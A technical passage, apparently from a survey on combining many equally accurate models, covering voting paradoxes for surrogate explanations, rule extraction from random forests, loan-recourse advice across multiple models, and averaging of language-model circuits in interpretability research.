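They prove that no method meeting these conditions always gives complete, consistent and deductively closed results. The factory example contains most of the proof. By anonymity and systematicity, whether the method accepts a statement can depend only on how many surrogates affirm it. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the method must accept all of them or none. If it accepts all three, the result contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but it did not accept P.

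The same argument covers any larger odd number of surrogates. The extra surrogates can be added in pairs, where P and Q both hold for one member and both fail for the other, so the three statements still have equal support. For an even number, a tie between "P and Q" and its negation is enough.

Weighting the surrogates by faithfulness breaks anonymity but does not remove the conflict. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, P and Q each get 0.7 of the weight, while "reject" gets only 0.4. With three surrogates, the conflict is ruled out only when one has more than half the weight, and that one then decides every question alone.

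### Voting on premises, on conclusions, or for the nearest consistent set

Any solution must give up one of the conditions or accept an incomplete or inconsistent result. Voting on premises lets the majority decide P and Q and then applies the rule, so the part is rejected. This gives up systematicity, because the decision on "reject" no longer depends on the votes about it. Voting on conclusions lets the majority decide only whether to reject, so the part is accepted and the explanation has to leave out at least one of P and Q.

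In the factory example, each kind of vote also defines a model that the analyst can run. Voting on the premises gives the middle value of each limit, 5.0 mm for thickness and 2.0 for roughness, which is also surrogate 1's rule. Voting on the conclusion rejects parts that are thinner than 5.0 mm with a roughness above 3.0, or thinner than 4.0 mm with a roughness above 2.0. This region is L-shaped on a plot of thickness against roughness, like that of the one-spike neurons, and no single pair of limits describes it.

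Which model is more faithful depends on the system. Suppose that of 100 recorded parts, 10 are 4.0 to 5.0 mm thick with a roughness of 2.0 to 3.0. Another four have a roughness of 2.0 to 3.0 but are thinner than 4.0 mm, and four more are 4.0 to 5.0 mm thick but have a roughness above 3.0. The table shows the number of wrong decisions for two possible systems.

| Wrong decisions in 100 | System with limits of 5.0 mm and 2.0 | System that spares parts slightly over both limits |
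|---|---|---|
| Surrogate 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Surrogate 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Surrogate 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Vote on premises | 0 | 10 |
| Vote on conclusions | 10 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 14 errors, all the surrogates and both votes are valid in either case, yet the votes still disagree. One decision of the system on a part like the one in the example resolves the disagreement, whereas a court has no outside answer to consult. If the record already contains that decision, the conclusion is not open to a vote.

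Another approach is to choose the consistent set of answers that has the fewest disagreements with the surrogates, as Kemeny's rule does for rankings. Each surrogate's own answers on P, Q and "reject" have four disagreements in total with the three surrogates. The only other consistent set, which answers no to everything, has five. The three surrogates' sets therefore tie, as the three rankings did in the cycle.

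Requiring more support gives up completeness instead. List and Pettit report that, with k statements to decide, accepting only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of the voters always gives consistent results. Each accepted statement is then false of fewer than 1/k of the surrogates, so at least one surrogate satisfies all of them. In the factory example this method accepts nothing, because no answer has more than two thirds of the votes. With ten statements, it requires more than 90% agreement on each.

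Majority voting also works when the surrogates can be ordered so that, for every statement, those for which it is true all come before or all come after those for which it is false. With an odd number of surrogates, the majority's judgments are then those of the middle one. For example, three surrogates with thickness limits of 5.0, 4.5 and 4.0 mm and roughness limits of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 meet this condition for any part, because both limits get looser from each surrogate to the next. Voting therefore gives the same result as the second surrogate. The original three don't meet the condition because surrogate 2 has a loose roughness limit and surrogate 3 a loose thickness limit.

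### Rules that recur in a random forest

Practical methods for combining rules rarely use a majority, since few rules recur in that many models. SIRUS, short for "Stable and Interpretable Rule Set", builds a short list of rules from a random forest. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, describe the version for yes-or-no outcomes, which works as follows:

1. Grow thousands of trees, allowing splits only at a few fixed points for each feature, usually the tenths of its distribution. Otherwise two trees would almost never share a limit.
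2. Turn every node of every tree into a rule that gives one probability if its conditions hold and another if they don't.
3. Keep the rules that occur in more than a chosen share of the trees.
4. Remove any rule that is a weighted combination of more frequent ones.
5. Average the outputs of the remaining rules.

The result for 887 *Titanic* passengers was a list of seven rules. One gives men a 19% chance of survival and everyone else 74%. Another gives first- and second-class passengers 56% and everyone else 24%. A first-class man meets both conditions, but the rules do not contradict each other because the prediction is an average of the rules' numbers.

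No tree in the forest consists of these seven rules, but the list is itself a model, and Bénard and colleagues tested it as one. Its error was 0.17, against 0.13 for the whole forest, which needs about 10,000 operations for one prediction. They measured error as one minus the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random survivor above a random victim. When they repeated the procedure on different portions of the data, two lists shared five or six rules on average.

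*Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to numerical outcomes. This version selects rules by how often they occur in the trees, then fits a weight to each instead of taking a plain average. It forbids negative weights, which correlated rules would otherwise produce. For ozone levels in Los Angeles, it kept 11 rules. The most frequent occurred in 29% of the trees and the least frequent in 3.9%, so a majority vote would have kept none. The rule with the largest weight, 0.31, occurred in only 6.3% of the trees.

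They compared the lists with single trees and forests on eight public data sets, four of which appear below. Stability is the average share of rules common to two lists built from different portions of the data.

| Data set | Rules | Stability | Unexplained variance: SIRUS | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Machine | 9 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
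| Housing | 6 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Abalone | 8 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Across all eight data sets, SIRUS predicted better than a single tree on four, as well on one and worse on three. Two competing methods that also extract rules from many trees had stabilities between 0.18 and 0.59. An analyst who wants a rule list as a surrogate could grow the forest on the system's outputs, and the test error would then measure faithfulness.

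Selecting rules by frequency can split the vote between correlated features. Suppose a rule on column A would occur in 6% of the trees and the threshold is 4%. If the data also contain an exact copy of A, about half of those trees may use the copy, leaving each version of the rule with about 3%. Neither would then be selected, even though 6% of the trees make the same split. Bénard and colleagues found that adding three shuffled copies of every feature left the results almost unchanged. But shuffling destroys a copy's relationship with the original, so the test did not cover duplicates.

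They also prove that with enough data SIRUS returns the same list every time, unless the threshold exactly equals the long-run frequency of some rule. This guarantee would hold even if the list consistently left out an important feature for the reason above.

### Choosing the most typical tree

Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, keep one tree and discard the rest. They had hospitals in mind, where doctors used to one tree may distrust a very different one produced by retraining on new patients.

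Their method needs a distance between trees. They describe a tree by its paths, each of which allows a range of values for every feature and ends in a predicted class. The distance between two paths is the sum of the differences between their ranges, each divided by the feature's full range, plus a penalty if the predicted classes differ. An optimization program matches the paths of one tree to those of the other so that the total distance is as small as possible.

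For example, let x and y run from 0 to 10. One tree predicts "no" when x is below 3 and "yes" otherwise. A second tree uses a threshold of 7 instead. Each pair of matching paths differs by 4 at one end of the range of x, which counts as 4/20 = 0.2, so the trees are 0.4 apart. A third tree, which predicts "no" when y is below 5 and "yes" otherwise, is 1.0 away from the first. The distance thus distinguishes a moved threshold from a change of feature, even if the trees are equally accurate.

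To choose a tree, Bertsimas and Digalakis trained one batch on part of the data and a second batch on all of it. They scored each tree in the second batch by its average distance from the first batch and its AUC on held-out cases. They discarded every tree for which another tree was at least as good on both scores and better on one. On six medical data sets, this left about five trees on average and never more than nine.

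| Average over six data sets | Most accurate tree | Most typical tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.763 |
| Average distance from first batch | 4.1% of maximum | 2.5% of maximum |
| Nodes | 55.9 | 43.5 |

The most typical tree was 38% closer to the first batch, but its AUC was about 0.04 lower. That difference may be overstated, because the paper describes only a training and a test portion of the data. If the most accurate tree was chosen using the same test cases it was scored on, its AUC of 0.80 is too high. On three of the six data sets, the most typical tree had a higher average AUC than a tree chosen by ordinary cross-validation.

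The chosen tree is already a model with known accuracy. SIRUS also produces a tested model, but that model is not one of the trained members of the ensemble. Borda, Kemeny and majority votes on single questions do not produce a model, so someone has to find or build one before measuring accuracy.

### What a single member hides

Reporting one member makes the explanation coherent by construction, as long as that member meets the tolerance. It also avoids cycles and broken rules, because a single model has one ranking and follows its own rule. List and Pettit's theorem does not rule this out, because reporting one member gives up anonymity, the requirement that all members count equally.

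The loss in representativeness is limited if the distance obeys the triangle inequality, as the count of disagreements and the tree distance both do. The most typical member's total distance from the others is then at most twice that of the best possible compromise. For example, suppose three surrogates rank four features as b, a, c, d; a, c, b, d; and a, b, d, c. Kemeny's rule returns a, b, c, d, which has three disagreements in total with the surrogates' rankings. No surrogate has that ranking, and each surrogate's own ranking has four disagreements in total with the other two.

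Reporting only surrogate 1's ranking from the cycle, a, b, c, also hides the disagreement. Two of the three surrogates rank a above b, and two rank b above c, but only surrogate 1 ranks a above c. The reader cannot tell from the ranking that this last comparison is a minority view.

Showing only the most typical surrogate can hide the alternatives. If 15 trees split on feature A and 10 split on its duplicate B, the most typical tree will normally use A, and the reader will not learn that B would do equally well. The larger group is also not necessarily more accurate, since it may be larger only because of how the training program breaks ties.

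Publishing a few more details with the chosen member recovers much of the information lost by publishing it alone. For a ranking, the analyst can add the share of members that support each comparison. For a tree, the analyst can add its average distance from the other trees and the valid tree farthest from it. In the factory example, the analyst could publish surrogate 1 with the ranges that the three surrogates allow for its limits, 4.0 to 5.0 mm and 2.0 to 3.0 micrometres. An engineer could then see that parts within those ranges are the ones to run through the system.

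## Combined advice from several loan models

People who are turned down for a loan usually want to know what to change before applying again. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the application that would reverse the decision, such as a $5,000 higher income. For a model M and an applicant x, it is an altered application c with M(c) ≠ M(x), and most methods look for the c closest to x. Researchers call advice that the person can act on "recourse", which rules out changes such as a lower age.

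Anyone who can run the model can check such advice by entering the application with the suggested changes. But a lender may have several equally accurate models, and advice that works for one often fails for another.

### Why advice for one model fails for another

Suppose past applicants' income and savings scores were almost always equal. Model A approves anyone with an income score of at least 50, and model B approves anyone with a savings score of at least 50. The two models agree on nearly every past case, so they are about equally accurate. Both reject a new applicant who scores 48 on each. The average of the two models approves anyone whose mean score is at least 50.

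| Advice | Income | Savings | Model A | Model B | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest change for A | 50 | 48 | approves | rejects | 2 |
| Nearest change for B | 48 | 50 | rejects | approves | 2 |
| Mean of those two changes | 49 | 49 | rejects | rejects | 1.4 |
| Nearest change for the average model | 50 | 50 | approves | approves | 2.8 |

Averaging the two pieces of advice gives a change that satisfies neither model. The nearest change that satisfies the average model satisfies both models here, but this is not guaranteed in general. Scores of 52 and 48 would also satisfy the average model, but model B would reject them.

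As with the duplicated columns in the opening section, the past data provide little evidence about cases where the two inputs differ, such as an applicant who has followed model A's advice. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, pointed out that advice resembling real cases is more likely to work across models than the smallest possible change. Scores of 50 and 50 fit the past pattern of matching inputs.

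Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how much harder it is to satisfy many models at once. The test used 24 linear models of German credit data and applicants whom at least half of the models had rejected. Each applicant's features could change by a total of at most 2 standard deviations. Within this limit, some change satisfied a single model for 92.5% of applicants on average. For 64.4% of applicants, all 24 models could be satisfied if the change could differ for each model. For 57.2%, one change satisfied all 24.

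Most of the drop therefore came from satisfying the strictest models, and only 7.2 percentage points came from requiring the same change for all the models. With a limit of 5, Jabbari's search found a common change for 99.7% of applicants.

### Six requirements

Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, choose the decision and the advice together. They start with a set of models and one piece of advice from each, which works for the model that produced it. Their method selects some of the models and some of the advice, and the selected models' decision becomes the final one. They want the selection to have six properties:

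- Non-emptiness: it contains at least one model and one piece of advice.
- Non-triviality: it contains more than one model.
- Model agreement: all selected models make the same decision about the applicant.
- Majority vote: no other decision has more support among all the models.
- Validity: every selected piece of advice reverses the decision of every selected model.
- Coherence: it contains a model if and only if it contains that model's advice.

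Validity requires the advice to work only for the selected models, because there may be no advice that works for every model. Coherence here means only that a model and its advice are selected or rejected together, which is different from the coherence of an aggregate.

### Five models and one applicant

In Jiang and colleagues' main example, models 1, 2 and 3 reject an applicant and models 4 and 5 accept. Each rejecting model has a proposed change that would make it accept. The table shows how these models respond to each change.

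| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Model 2 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Model 3 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Augmented ensembling and robust ensembling are two simple ways to add advice to a majority vote. Augmented ensembling keeps the majority's models and all their advice. The applicant gets three suggestions, each of which fails for one of the models that rejected the application. Robust ensembling keeps only the advice that works for all three models. None of it does, so the applicant gets a rejection and no advice.

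Jiang and colleagues prove that these faults are general. With more than two models, augmented ensembling satisfies every property except validity, and robust ensembling satisfies every property except non-emptiness and coherence.

### Models and advice as arguments

Their own method, argumentative ensembling, comes from computational argumentation, a field of AI that represents conflicting information as arguments that attack or support one another. It works as follows:

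1. Treat every model and every piece of advice as an argument.
2. Let each model and its own advice support each other.
3. Let two models attack each other if they make different decisions about the applicant.
4. Let a model and a piece of advice attack each other if the advice does not change that model's decision.
5. If the user has ranked the models, keep an attack only if the attacker ranks at least as high as its target. Advice has the same rank as its model.
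6. Find the groups that have no internal conflict and can defend themselves, which means that some member attacks every outside argument that attacks the group. A group must also not support anything it attacks, which keeps each model together with its advice.
7. Select the largest such group, and choose at random if there is a tie.

Jiang and colleagues prove that treating each model and its advice as a single argument gives the same result, provided each model's advice works for that model. Two such arguments conflict if the models disagree about the applicant or if either model's advice fails for the other model.

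Without a ranking, every attack is mutual, so any group without internal conflict can defend itself. In the example, pair 2 conflicts with pairs 1 and 3, but pairs 1 and 3 are compatible, as are pairs 4 and 5. The groups {1, 3} and {4, 5} therefore tie, and a random choice would decide whether the applicant gets the loan. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues broke such ties in favour of the majority's decision, which here would mean a rejection with changes 1 and 3 as advice.

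Jiang and colleagues then rank the models by accuracy, using simplicity to break ties. This removes some of the attacks.

| Model | Decision | Accuracy | Simplicity | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | 0.85 | 0 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 2 | reject | 0.87 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 3 | reject | 0.86 | 1 | 2, 5 |
| 4 | accept | 0.86 | 0.5 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | accept | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2 |

Models 1 and 3 are still compatible, but they can no longer counter the attacks from models 2 and 5, which rank higher. Model 2 can counter its only attacker, model 5, but is compatible with no other model. Models 4 and 5 are compatible, and model 5 attacks both of their attackers, models 2 and 3. The largest group is therefore {4, 5}, and the applicant gets the loan although three of the five models rejected the application. The accompanying advice describes changes that would lose the applicant the loan.

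Small differences in accuracy produced this result. Model 5's accuracy is 0.01 higher than model 3's, a difference of five cases in a test set of 500. The method uses only the order of the models, so a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 0.10.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the selection always satisfies non-emptiness, model agreement, validity and coherence. Agreement and validity hold because any violation would be an attack inside the group. Non-emptiness holds because a top-ranked model and its advice can counter every attack on them, so at least one group always qualifies. Non-triviality holds if a top-ranked model agrees with another model and the advice of each works for the other. The five-model example shows that the selection does not always satisfy majority vote.

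They also study a looser version that drops the condition on support in step 6. It guarantees only agreement and validity, and it can return two pieces of advice and no model.

### Results on three data sets

Jiang and colleagues tested the methods on up to 500 cases from each of three data sets, covering home equity credit lines, reoffending and German credit risk. For each data set they trained 150 small neural networks, then drew five random sets each of 10, 20 and 30 networks. The table gives the results for 30 networks from *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the same method without a ranking of the models.

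| | Home credit lines | Reoffending | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in the majority | 94% | 98% | 81% |
| Majority networks for which an average piece of the majority's advice works | 62% | 53% | 73% |
| Cases where robust ensembling finds no advice | 41% | 56% | 70% |
| Cases where argumentative ensembling finds no advice | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Networks that argumentative ensembling selects | 46% | 31% | 55% |
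| Cases where argumentative ensembling agrees with the majority | 98% | 99% | 94% |

Robust ensembling found no advice in 34% to 51% of cases, even with only ten networks. These figures cover all test cases, including people with a favourable decision, for whom the "advice" is a change that would reverse it. The failure rate for people who need advice could be higher or lower.

In the 2025 experiments on newly drawn sets of networks, argumentative ensembling without a ranking had accuracy within 0.007 of the majority vote's on two data sets. On credit risk, its accuracy was 0.682 to 0.685, compared with 0.696 to 0.709 for the majority vote.

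Ranking the networks by accuracy gave the highest accuracy in almost every comparison, but this result needs careful interpretation. Jiang and colleagues made sure that no two networks in a set had the same accuracy, so one always ranked above the rest. They prove that this top-ranked network belongs to every group that qualifies. Since all the selected networks agree, the final decision is always that of the most accurate network. They ranked the networks by accuracy on the same test cases they used to score the methods, which favours this variant.

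Finding the largest group took almost no time for fewer than 30 networks. The time grew with the number of networks, which went up to 100, and also depended on the number of conflicts. The program must first test every piece of advice on every network, which takes 900 predictions per person for 30 networks and 10,000 for 100.

### What the guarantee covers

Argumentative ensembling gives advice that holds for every model it selects, and each of those is a real, trained model. However, it may select only a few models, and its decision may go against the majority. On the reoffending data, about 29 of 30 networks agreed on a typical decision, but the method selected only about nine. The advice is not guaranteed to hold for the other 20.

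Someone who needs just one workable change may do better with the simpler rule of choosing whichever piece of the majority's advice works for the most networks. An average piece worked for about 15 of those 29 networks, so the best one must work for about 15 or more. The advice from argumentative ensembling may also work for some networks outside the selected group, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how many.

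The final decision can go against the majority even when all the models rank equally. Suppose seven of ten models reject an applicant, but no two of the seven give advice that works for both. If the three accepting models have compatible advice, they form the largest group and the applicant gets the loan. But disagreement about how to fix an application is weak evidence that the application was good, and compatible advice may just mean that the models are nearly identical.

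Whether the advice helps also depends on how the lender will decide next time. If all five models in the example vote again, any one of changes 1, 2 and 3 would turn the 3–2 rejection into an acceptance, provided models 4 and 5 still accept. This is because each change makes at least one of the three rejecting models accept. Robust ensembling nevertheless recommends none of these changes. If the lender instead repeats argumentative ensembling on the new application, the method may select a different group of models, and the earlier guarantee does not apply to that group. The guarantee holds if the lender commits to judging the new application with the models selected the first time.

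### Searching for a change that satisfies every model

Jiang and colleagues' method only selects from existing advice. In the example with income and savings, models A and B reject each other's advice, so robust ensembling would return nothing, even though raising both scores to 50 would satisfy both models.

Jabbari searches for such a common change directly. In each round, the algorithm finds the best allowed change for a weighted mixture of the models, then gives more weight to the models that are furthest from approving the changed application. For linear models with a suitable loss, Jabbari proves that the average of the changes from all rounds approaches the best common change. Averaging the changes is safe in this case because the loss is convex in the altered application. The proof does not cover neural networks or decision trees.

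A change that satisfies every trained model can still fail for other good models. Jabbari computed advice for 12 neural networks trained on the German credit data, with a limit of 3 on the total change, and tested it on 50 new networks. The advice satisfied all 12 original networks in 94% of cases but all 50 new ones in 20%. The smallest change that satisfied all 12 original networks never satisfied all 50 new ones.

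Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, therefore look for advice that works throughout the Rashomon set, which they approximate with an ellipsoid. For a linear model, the altered application c must satisfy

θ̂ᵀc − √(2ε cᵀH⁻¹c) ≥ t

Here θ̂ is the best model's weights, t is the score needed for approval, and ε is the error tolerance. The matrix H measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from θ̂. The left-hand side is the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to c. The subtracted term is large where the data only weakly constrain the weights, for example when income rises but savings do not. The formula therefore favours raising both. For neural networks, the ellipsoid covers only changes to the last layer's weights.

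Advice that works across many models requires more of the applicant. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) studied the related case of a lender who replaces its model after giving advice. Across 39 data sets, advice that worked for more of the possible replacements tended to push people towards profiles common among those with favourable outcomes, which often reflect the majority group. It also tended to widen the gap between groups in how much people had to change.

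One proposal is for lenders to share the burden by training several equally good replacement models and deploying the one under which the most advice still works. If a given piece of advice still works under a random replacement with probability p, it works under at least one of k independent replacements with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 0.875 for p = 0.5 and k = 3. The formula applies to one person, but a lender must choose one model for everybody. In experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models helped most when about half of the advice would otherwise have still worked, and helped little when almost none would have.

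If the models are surrogates for a lender's system, the applicant needs advice that works on that system. An analyst who can run the system should use the surrogates to suggest changes to the application, then test each one on the system, starting with the smallest. Without that access, the safest choice is advice that works for every model in the Rashomon set, although, like a consensus order, it can fail if the system is outside the set.

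## Averaged circuits in language models

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's internal connections that can perform a task without the rest of the network. Researchers use circuits to explain how a language model performs a specific task. Like a surrogate, a circuit reproduces the network's outputs, but it is made of the network's own parts. Many different circuits often reproduce the same outputs, and researchers have begun to combine them by averaging and voting. They can then run the combined circuit to check whether it performs the task.

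### Circuits and edge attribution

The language models in this section are transformers. Their main components are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input, so each one can influence those after it. Researchers draw these possible influences as the edges of a graph. The graph for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has about 32,500 edges.

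Indirect object identification is a standard test task. After "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom handed the keys to", the model should prefer "Ann" to "Tom".

Edge attribution scores each edge by how much it contributes to the task. Activation patching computes this score exactly. The researcher runs the model on a sentence and on a corrupted version with a different right answer, then replaces one edge's value in the original run with its value from the corrupted run and measures the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once by multiplying the difference between an edge's two values by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that value. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two inputs. Researchers usually average the scores over many sentences and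 keep the highest-scoring edges.

To test a circuit, they leave its edges active and freeze all the others at their values from the corrupted sentence. Let m be the margin by which the model's raw score for the right answer exceeds its score for the wrong one. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, define a circuit's faithfulness as

(m(circuit) − m(no edges)) / (m(whole model) − m(no edges))

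A value of 1 means that the circuit favors the right answer as strongly as the model does. Unlike the R² in the opening section, this ratio can exceed 1, and a circuit with a value of 3 imitates the model badly.

### Many perfect circuits in one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria single out one circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to run every possible circuit, and 85 circuits made no errors. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the neurons' activity, and found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit.

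Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by harmless extra edges, but preferring the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation. Larger networks had more explanations, with a median of 38 for hidden layers of two neurons and 910,000 for layers of five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks.

Language models are too large for such a complete search. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead searched GPT-2 for one circuit and then another, with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. For indirect object identification they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. On eight other tests the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was more than 91% accurate.

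Different circuits are not always equally good. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated EAP-IG on 100 resampled data sets for each model and task. On average, the resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.56 with each other and disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs, so many of them imitated it poorly. Their paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, distinguishes this instability, which more data might fix, from non-uniqueness, which would remain even with unlimited data.

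### A vote that removes every alternative

Suppose a task needs edge s, which carries the name, and any one of edges p, q and r, each of which can pass the name to the output. Three searches return the circuits {s, p}, {s, q} and {s, r}, all of which perform the task.

| Way of combining | Combined circuit | Performs the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | s | no |
| Unanimity | s | no |
| Union | s, p, q, r | yes, if the edges do not interfere |
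| Choosing one member | s and one of p, q, r | yes |

Each of p, q and r appears in only one of the three circuits, so the majority vote drops them all. Every circuit contains at least one of them, but voting on each edge separately breaks this requirement, just as voting on each condition separately broke the factory's rule. Exact patching can also miss p, because q and r still deliver the name, much as LOCO missed each of two duplicated columns.

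The union performs the task here but is not minimal, since it would still do so with any two of p, q and r removed. It can also distort the behaviour. Suppose that p, q and r each add 1 to the right answer's margin, and another edge t in the full model subtracts 2. The full model and each two-edge circuit then have a margin of 1. The union leaves out t, so it still gives the right answer, but with a margin of 3 and therefore a faithfulness of 3.

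Averaging scores and keeping a fixed number of edges avoids the empty result. If each search scores its own edges 1 and the others 0, the mean scores are 1 for s and 1/3 for p, q and r. The top two edges, s and one of the others, then form a working circuit.

Averaging edge scores across circuits can fail when an alternative route has several edges. Suppose one circuit is {s, p1, p2} and another is {s, q1, q2}, and each route needs both of its edges. The four route edges tie at a mean score of 1/2, and a three-edge circuit can include only two of them along with s. Four of the six possible pairs mix the two routes, so breaking the tie at random produces a circuit that fails two times out of three.

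### Votes on real circuits

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models in the Pythia family of open language models. The task was to copy a word from earlier in the text, and they varied only how common the words were. The circuits had different edges, but the edges shared across most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

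Chen and colleagues obtained a similar result by keeping only the edges found in every circuit. Their 20 circuits for indirect object identification had 929 edges on average and shared only 11. Those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate, and just three of them reached 86.7%.

This core depended on mixing sentences that name the object's recipient first with sentences that name the recipient second. When Chen and colleagues searched for a circuit for each kind separately, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges.

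The two nearly separate circuits also give a reason to be careful with unions of circuits. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, but the remaining model has an accuracy of 46.2%, about the same as guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the other remaining edges interfere with the second circuit.

At a finer scale, the members may share almost nothing. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then kept the parts that appeared in at least a given share of these circuits. They did this for six tasks and five models. The table shows how much of an average example's circuit these shared parts covered when each circuit contained the top 10% of the model's parts by EAP-IG score.

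| Parts kept | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| In at least half of the circuits | 88.6% (median) | 3.9% (median) |
| In every circuit | 38.5% (mean) | almost none |

Removing the parts that appeared in at least half of the circuits usually reduced the model's performance more than removing a random set of the same size. This shows that the shared parts matter, but not that they can do the task alone. In the worked example, the model cannot perform the task without s, but s is not enough on its own.

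Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, add a guarantee to the vote. They run the search on many random subsets of the examples. They include a component if more than a share τ of the runs select it, exclude it if more than τ reject it, and otherwise abstain. They prove that, with high confidence, these decisions stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where r is

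log(1.5 − τ) / log(p)

rounded down, and p is the probability of leaving out each example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5.

The guarantee covers only stability. If the subsets led equally often to {s, p}, {s, q} and {s, r}, the method would certify, at τ = 0.6, that s belongs in the circuit and that p, q and r do not. The certified circuit, s alone, would never work. Anani and colleagues therefore also tested how well their circuits work. On GPT-2 small, the circuits were at least as accurate as ordinary ones and had up to 80% fewer edges.

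### Averaging over different prompts

Most circuit searches average edge scores over sentences built from several templates. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test subject-verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped heavily within each group and hardly at all between them, so averaging over all the sentences mixes two different sets of edges. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports separate clusters for the two kinds of sentence in indirect object identification.

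Makou and colleagues' results show that circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. Their circuits for common and rare words worked on each other's inputs. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished the rules. Before averaging, a researcher can therefore run each template's circuit on the other templates. If a circuit fails on another template, it is better to report the circuits separately.

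Mixing circuits can have practical consequences. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one sentence to try to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop's 2025 shared task compared ways of finding circuits on a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Entrants supplied circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, or scores from which the organizers built them. The organizers measured the circuits' faithfulness on hidden test data and summarized it in two ways:

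- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. Zero is best.

The two measures can disagree. In the worked example, the union's faithfulness of 3 raises CPR but counts as a gap of 2 under CMD.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined several scoring methods. In their parallel version, they scored each edge with EAP and two variants of EAP-IG, then merged the three scores by mean, weighted mean, maximum or minimum. The maximum corresponds roughly to the union of the methods' circuits and the minimum to their intersection, which is {s} in the worked example. The mean worked best.

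The sequential version used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns through training which edges to keep. A hybrid averaged the three scores with those from the sequential version. The table gives averages over three model-task pairs on the hidden test data.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.59 | 0.03 |
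| Mean of three scores | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG followed by edge pruning | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid | 1.83 | 0.03 |

The plain mean was no better on average than EAP-IG alone. It raised CPR on two of the pairs but lowered it from 1.15 to 0.79 on the third, a multiple-choice task with only 50 hidden test questions. The hybrid had the highest CPR, but its CMD was no better than EAP-IG's. Averaging therefore produced circuits that favoured the right answer more strongly but did not match the model more closely.

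Another team dropped edges whose scores changed sign between resamples of the data, and did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was a clear winner, because the best one depended on the measure.

These averages combine results from several methods applied to one network, whereas most averages in the earlier sections combined separate models. The three EAP scores all estimate the effect of patching a given edge. As with repeated SHAP estimates for one network, averaging can cancel independent errors, but it can't remove an error that all the methods share.

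Other pairs of methods agree much less. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different rule for tracing the output back through the network. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Averaging such scores may mix different accounts of the network instead of reducing noise.

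### The current leader

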